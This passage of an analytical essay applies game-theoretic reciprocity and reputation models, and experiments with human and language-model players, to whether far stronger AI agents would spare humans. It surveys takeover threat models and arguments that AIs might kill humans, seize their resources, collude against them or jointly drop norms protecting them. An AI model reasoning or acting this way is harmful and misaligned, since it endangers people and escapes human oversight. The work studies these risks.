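The researchers recruited 436 people online, and 203 pairs finished the game, which lasted at least 20 rounds. Pairs gained most under aligned inequality, where the more productive person had more to contribute. Most of the richer players in these pairs gave the same share of their tokens as their partner, even though this meant giving three times as much. Under misaligned inequality, contributions were much lower and followed no clear norm. In 12% of rounds, the poorer player gave all 25 tokens and the richer player also gave 25, only a third of their own tokens.

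In *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games*, Wang, Hilbe and Zhang (2026) repeated the test in person with more than 1,600 participants. Aligned inequality again produced the largest gains. Both players in a pair gave everything in 43.5% of rounds under aligned inequality and in 18.3% under misaligned inequality. The advantage also appeared in groups of four.

The benefit of giving more productive people larger endowments disappeared when the pool paid a fixed reward only if contributions reached a threshold. Groups with unequal endowments reached the threshold less often than groups with equal endowments, even if the richer members were more productive. Members had to agree on how much each should contribute, and they may have disagreed about whether it was fairer to give equal amounts or equal shares of their endowments.

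Wang and colleagues also fitted a learning model in which players could dislike unequal amounts, unequal shares or both. The best fit put all the weight on shares for the original game, and some weight on each for the threshold game.

### How much inequality is best

Some inequality can therefore support direct repayment, provided that it favours productive people. *Efficiency and resilience of cooperation in asymmetric social dilemmas* (Hübner, Staab and colleagues, 2024) shows that, for groups of any size, the best amount of inequality depends on the aim. If the aim is resilience, the best amount lets full cooperation survive at the lowest possible chance of another round. If the aim is efficiency, it gives the largest total payoff that full cooperation can produce at a given chance of another round.

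For the pair with productivities of 1.9 and 1.3, the most resilient division gives the more productive person 69% of the endowment. Cooperation then needs only a 17% chance of another round and yields a gain of 71%. If the chance of another round is 50%, the most efficient division gives her 87% of the endowment and raises the gain to 82%, but full cooperation fails if the chance falls below 50%.

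The least productive people receive a much larger share when the aim is resilience than when it is efficiency. Hübner and colleagues consider three people with productivities of 2.7, 1.5 and 1.1. Their equations give shares of 51%, 26% and 23% for the most resilient division. With a 30% chance of another round, the most efficient division is 59%, 33% and 8%. In simulations where players learned by trial and error, the group did best with 65%, 35% and nothing for the least productive person. When learning was noisy, the best division generally shifted towards the most resilient one.

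In this game, a person without an endowment still receives an equal share of the pool. If the other two contribute everything, all three end the round with the same payoff. The person without an endowment does much better here than under the coalition of the able, which gives the weak nothing, but this depends on nobody being able to withhold the pool from one member alone. If the same three people helped each other in pairs, the one without an endowment would have nothing to give in return.

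The case for inequality also weakens as groups grow. In the most resilient division of endowments, the largest can be at most (n − 1)/(n − p) times the smallest, where n is the group size and p is the highest productivity. If p is 2.7, the limit is 6.7 in a group of three and 1.1 in a group of 18. In a large group, everyone gets back so little of their own contribution that differences in productivity hardly affect the temptation to hold back. Hübner (2025), in *Reciprocity and inequality in social dilemmas*, adds that letting contributions vary over time can achieve more for each unit contributed, and can raise total payoffs if people can save.

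### Benefit, sacrifice and people with nothing

These experiments give some support to both assumptions about observers. Models in which people seek out strong partners fit how people choose between equally fair partners, and how observers judge givers when they don't know what the givers had. Norms that credit givers for what they sacrifice fit better when observers can see each giver's means and the rich give a smaller share. A poor person's reputation may therefore depend as much on whether others know the person is poor as on how generous the person is.

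The gaps in wealth were modest, though. The rich had 3.3 times as much as the poor in Hackel and Zaki's experiments, five times as much in Raihani and Barclay's, three times as much in the tests of direct repayment, and about 14 times as much in the public goods game with hidden or visible incomes. Everyone in these experiments had something to give.

Raihani and Barclay say it is unclear whether their results would hold for far larger differences in wealth. If the rich giver in their experiment had $500 instead of $2.50, choosing the fair poor giver when there was a 10% chance of a change would lower the average payoff by about $65 instead of 11 cents. Many people who can afford to give up 11 cents to reward fairness might not give up $65.

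A person with nothing can be the better partner if fortunes change often enough. Suppose a rich person with wealth R and a penniless one trade places with probability x. A stingy rich partner, who gives a fifth of what they have, then gives 0.2(1 − x)R on average, and a fair penniless partner, who gives half, gives 0.5xR. The fair partner gives more whenever x exceeds about 29%, however large R is. But the chooser would have to know that the penniless person is fair. People with nothing give nothing whether they are fair or stingy, so neither the amount nor the share they give can show whether they would give if they had money.

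## What the models imply for humans among far stronger AI agents

All humans could end up with nothing to give if AI agents became far better than people at everything people can offer. Some writers hope that such agents would treat humans well anyway, because other powerful agents would think less of any that didn't. In the models' terms, humans would be low-capacity recipients, and the AIs would be both the donors and the observers.

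The argument requires that each AI wants something from the other AIs, and that the others would hold it against that AI if it mistreated humans. It doesn't require any AI to care about humans. Most of the disagreement is about whether the other AIs would hold the mistreatment against it.

### Who makes the argument and who rejects it

In *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter to a future AI, Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023) argue that if it killed humans and took their possessions, other AIs might see this as a breach of property rights and trust it less in trade. They add that sparing humans would signal its trustworthiness to those AIs and to any aliens it later met. One reader, replying in the role of an AI indifferent to humans, asked why other unfriendly AIs would trust it any less for killing humans. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller writes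 that our best hope is the chance that even unaligned AIs find some practical benefit in preserving humanity, and puts the odds of survival at 10% to 40%.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a related argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), where he compares humans among vastly more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. If robots keep the peace with humans under the same law they use among themselves, he expects humans to live comfortably on their savings. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he adds that others need only be similar enough to us to keep the peace through methods such as trade, contracts and treaties. But robots would have to enforce this law against other robots, so this protection also depends on whether the strong would punish each other for harming the weak.

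In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a much larger audience of advanced civilisations, superintelligences or the operators of a simulation. He suggests that they may share norms that a new AI would be prudent to follow. He doesn't argue that these norms would protect humans, and he mentions that more powerful civilisations may have more influence over them. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that the idea's assumptions about the motives of aliens and AIs need better grounding.

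In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejects this hope. He predicts that twenty superintelligences with different goals would "cooperate with each other but not with humanity", because humans can't reason reliably about such agents' code and so can't take part in their agreements. *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* also predicts that AIs would side with each other against humans. It says they could plausibly read each other's code but wouldn't need to. A reader replied that partly aligned AIs would more naturally form a coalition around humanity, because humanity is what their goals have in common.

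*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an essay that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a warning from history. European powers broke treaties with Native American peoples once those peoples could no longer resist. Any harm to the Europeans' reputation did not stop them. The essay suggests that they had no spotless reputation to lose, and that their moral instincts may not have extended to strangers. The broken treaties fit an exclusive norm, though the essay also notes that some Europeans mostly kept their agreements.

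### How the quantities apply to humans

The models can't settle this dispute, but they show which quantities it depends on. The table gives each quantity's likely effect and how well it fits the case.

| Quantity | Likely effect on humans | How sure the mapping is |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents able to help | Helps if AIs deal mostly with each other | Unsure, because it depends on how one counts humans |
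| Cost of sparing or helping humans | Helps | Fairly sure for resources, unsure for speed and risk |
| How often a strong AI needs others | Hurts as AIs become self-sufficient | Fairly sure |
| Whether others see what an AI does | Helps against killing, less against neglect | Fairly sure |
| Whether inability is permanent | Hurts | Sure for humans, unsure for AIs |
| Kinship or shared interest | Could help or hurt | Unsure |

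With twenty AIs and eight billion people, the share able to help, w, would be close to zero, and helping would collapse in most of the models. But an AI in need would turn to other AIs, so the share that matters to it is much higher. If humanity counts as a single party beside twenty AIs, w is about 95%. The AIs would then gain little by excluding humans, because they would seldom have to help humans anyway.

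A sufficiently powerful AI would give up very little by leaving humans alone. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky puts Earth's share of the Sun's light at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 1 part in 2.2 billion. A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that an AI could increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth by killing humans. Yudkowsky uses his figure to argue against counting on an AI's generosity. He points out that the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and that Arnault still wouldn't send you that much.

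An argument from reputation, however, is stronger when an AI would give up little by sparing Earth, because even a small risk of condemnation can then outweigh the loss. If an AI that lost its good standing would also lose 1% of a year's income, a 1 in 22 million chance of this each year would be reason enough to leave Earth its sunlight.

However, the donation game repeats, whereas extermination happens once. An AI that took the sunlight permanently would gain 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its annual income every year. Under a forgiving rule such as Simple Standing, it could regain its good standing the next time it helped. If it lost 1% of one year's income before then, it would come out ahead after 22 million years, a short time given that the Sun has billions of years left. To deter such a patient agent, the other agents would have to keep punishing it.

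Sparing humans may also require an AI to give up more than sunlight. The same commenter points out that an AI developing as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a side effect, so it would have to slow down to spare them. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* adds that strategies for taking power might work better if they involve killing many people.

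**Need.** An AI that can do everything for itself loses little when others refuse to help it, and one more powerful than all the others combined loses nothing. This matters somewhat less if helping takes little from the AI. If it gives up 0.1 to help a human and gains 4 when another AI helps it, it has a reason to help as long as it needs others more than once for every 40 requests it gets. AIs that specialise and trade could easily need others that often, but it is risky to assume that they would keep specialising as their abilities grow.

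Other AIs would almost certainly notice if humanity were exterminated. They might not notice if one of them slowly let people's living conditions decline, or might not hear about it from a source they believed. If an AI's treatment of humans is harder to see than its treatment of other AIs, it can do best by helping only AIs.

Miller, Häggström and colleagues also suggest that aliens may be watching, or that the AI may be in a simulation designed to test it. The sacrifice is so small, at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, that even an unlikely observer could matter. But an AI would also have to consider unlikely observers who want something else, and it has little evidence about what any of them would reward.

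**Permanence.** Humans who had fallen far behind would probably never catch up, so AIs could not expect humans to help them later. But AIs might want insurance against being made obsolete by newer models. Suppose that every AI is strong for ten turns and obsolete for ten, with b = 4 and c = 1. Over its life, it earns 30 if the strong help everyone and 15 if they help only each other. Even selfish AIs would therefore want a norm that protects the obsolete. They could do slightly better if the norm excluded humans, who were never strong in the relevant sense. The norm would protect humans only if AIs couldn't easily exclude them or didn't dare to.

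Under Sugden's rule, people keep their good standing if nobody asks them for help, and AIs would have little reason to ask humans. This helps humans only if AIs give them good standing to begin with.

**Kinship and shared interest.** Copies of the same AI model might have more in common with each other than members of any human family do, and humans would be outside that group. This favours generosity among AIs and possibly joint action against everyone else. In Jones's model, though, kinship helps a generous norm become common and isn't needed once everyone follows it. Developers could make such a norm common without kinship by training many AIs to follow it from the start, if the training lasted.

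Redwood Research mentions that AIs might also care slightly about humans, or that other powerful entities might compensate AIs for keeping humans alive. If an AI could give humans a benefit of 4 by an act that lowered its own payoff by 0.001, it would only need to value their gain at more than 1/4,000 of its own. Yudkowsky would reply that the AI still has to value humans' gain in particular, and that a mind with some other goal has no reason to value it even that much.

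### Leaving an inclusive norm alone or together

Yudkowsky's twenty AIs can also illustrate how stable an inclusive norm would be. Suppose humanity is a twenty-first party that can never help, and all the parties need help equally often in a very long game. An AI that refuses to help humanity expects to need help about once before it can restore its standing. Each of the other AIs has a 1 in 20 chance of being the possible helper on that occasion, so with b = 4, the refusing AI loses an average of 0.2 for each AI that condemns the refusal.

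If helping humanity lowers an AI's payoff by 1, the AI gains by refusing only if fewer than five of the other nineteen AIs condemn the refusal. If helping lowers its payoff by 0.1, condemnation from a single AI is enough to deter it from refusing. AIs that don't care about people would keep helping them because the other AIs would object to any that stopped. This is the most hopeful result for humans, and it depends on helping taking little from an AI, which also makes human survival seem unimportant to it.

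The result changes if all twenty AIs stop condemning such refusals at the same time. Each saves 0.1 on one turn in 20, or 0.005 a turn on average. If an AI gives up 1 to help another AI, each earns 2.85 a turn from the others, so the saving is tiny but still a gain. Yudkowsky's prediction is therefore consistent with the models if the AIs can coordinate.

*Might law save us from uncaring AI* gives two reasons why stronger AI agents might not rob humans. Anyone who proposes robbing a minority risks punishment before winning over a majority, and so does anyone who hears the proposal and keeps quiet. A majority that succeeds also sets a precedent that could make some of its own members the next victims. In the example, an AI should refuse to join if doing so adds more than about 1 chance in 570 that the others will later exclude it too and leave it with nothing. If sparing humans costs only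 Yudkowsky's 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its income, the limit is 1 chance in 2.2 billion, and few agents could be that sure their allies wouldn't exclude them.

The precedent set by robbing humans matters less if there is an obvious place to stop. The essay warns that a clear division between humans and AIs would provide one, by making robbing humans look like a special case. The division would also let AIs guess which side the others would take without any risky discussion. The essay recommends blurring the line with many kinds of robots and human-robot combinations, trade and friendship between them, and above all one set of laws for everyone. Martinez-Vaquero's model of discrimination supports the worry about visible groups.

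Stakes this small also mean that other considerations could override the norm. If AIs saw one chance in a million that humans would build a rival capable of ruining them, that risk would outweigh the value of Earth's sunlight by a factor of about 2,000. Fear of setting a precedent might still protect humans, but only if it were stronger than the AIs' fear of humans.

Sparing humans also wouldn't do much to improve an AI's reputation among its peers, since all of them could easily do it. They could learn more from an AI's refusal to spare humans. An AI that takes something of almost no value to it from victims who can't retaliate might do the same to an ally that has fallen behind. Whether this bothers the other AIs depends on whether they expect to fall behind themselves.

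### Agents that can inspect each other

In evolutionary models, an inclusive norm can survive even if everyone able to give would prefer to abandon it, because a new strategy has to succeed while it is rare. AI agents could instead work out the alternatives in advance and all switch at once.

The AI agents might also be able to read each other's code. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* describes FairBot, a program MIRI researchers designed for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages and have no information about each other's past.

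This weakens the basis of the argument from reputation. Observers care about past conduct because they can't see intentions, so an AI that can verify that a partner will keep its agreements with AIs learns nothing more of use from how that partner treats humans. The essay compares such a partner to a used-car dealer who cheats everyone except mechanics, so a mechanic can safely buy from him. PrudentBot, another of MIRI's programs, even betrays some partners that would cooperate anyway, while cooperating with those it can't exploit.

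Inspection could also help humans. An AI could verify that others would punish anyone who harmed people, making the threat of punishment more credible than the one behind most human laws. It could also see that humans were unable to help, so excusing them wouldn't encourage the strong to pose as weak. But both benefits require AIs that already want to keep humans within the norm. If the AIs are indifferent, inspection mostly removes the uncertainty that made leaving the norm dangerous, while the small gain from leaving remains.

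The objection is weaker if powerful AIs hide their code or can't understand each other well enough to prove anything about future behaviour. They would then have to judge each other by track records, as people do. Yudkowsky and Soares treat proof as a stand-in for more general reasoning and don't expect real AIs to rely on proof.

### Experiments with artificial agents

Researchers have begun to test whether artificial agents respond to reputation as the models predict. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language models play a donation game in which no two agents met twice, and told each agent to maximise its own long-term payoff. Agents alternated between giving and receiving, and only the donor and recipient saw what the donor did. In one condition, the recipient then posted a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to criticism.

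The researchers tested eight models from 2024 and 2025, with five runs each. The table shows how often donors helped when the game had no known end.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0% | 94% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
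| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models and the rest as chat models. Without gossip, a selfish agent had nothing to gain from helping, and the reasoning models never helped. Even with gossip, they mostly refused if they knew when the game would end, because a good reputation has no value in the last round. Some chat models went on helping in both situations. The reasoning models' behaviour is a mixed result for humans, because it suggests that capable agents will follow incentives like those in the reciprocity models, including the incentive to stop helping once they no longer need anyone's good opinion.

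Cooperation also fell sharply when the researchers replaced gossip messages with a bare 0 or 1 and gave agents no shared meaning for the two digits. Agents coped with two attackers who never helped, praised each other and spread false criticism. Under most models, the agents earned more than the attackers.

The reinforcement learners in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* adapt through trial and error instead of reasoning about the rules. Some began by always refusing and still learned the strategies that go with each of the leading eight norms. The study also describes a game without reputation, in which learners who start out optimistic about cooperation can keep cooperating out of habit because they refuse too rarely to discover that refusing always gives a higher payoff. If b is four times c, this can happen when they choose at random less than half of the time. An AI could likewise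 be kind to people only until it has explored the alternatives.

Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, tested whether a single learner can fit into a population that already has a norm. The other agents followed versions of Simple Standing or Stern Judging that allowed partial help. The learner built models of them from public records and used these to calculate how each of its acts would affect the way others later treated it. It reached 99% of the benchmark for full cooperation. Four standard learning methods ended up responding the same way in every situation.

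This supports the claim that an inclusive norm could be self-enforcing even among selfish newcomers, provided that they can work out what the others reward. In a population with an exclusive norm, the same skill would lead newcomers to refuse to help humans. Chen's language models copied whichever treatment of the other group they had seen, which also suggests that the norm AIs first encounter could matter a great deal.

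None of these studies gives agents unequal capacity. Zhu and colleagues start every agent with the same endowment, and all of the donation games use the same costs and benefits for everyone. The closest case to a helpless agent is one that Zhu and colleagues programmed always to refuse to help and never to post messages. The others helped it less and less as gossip about it spread, which was justified because it could have helped. An agent with nothing to give would have built up the same record, but it could have used language to explain why it didn't help.
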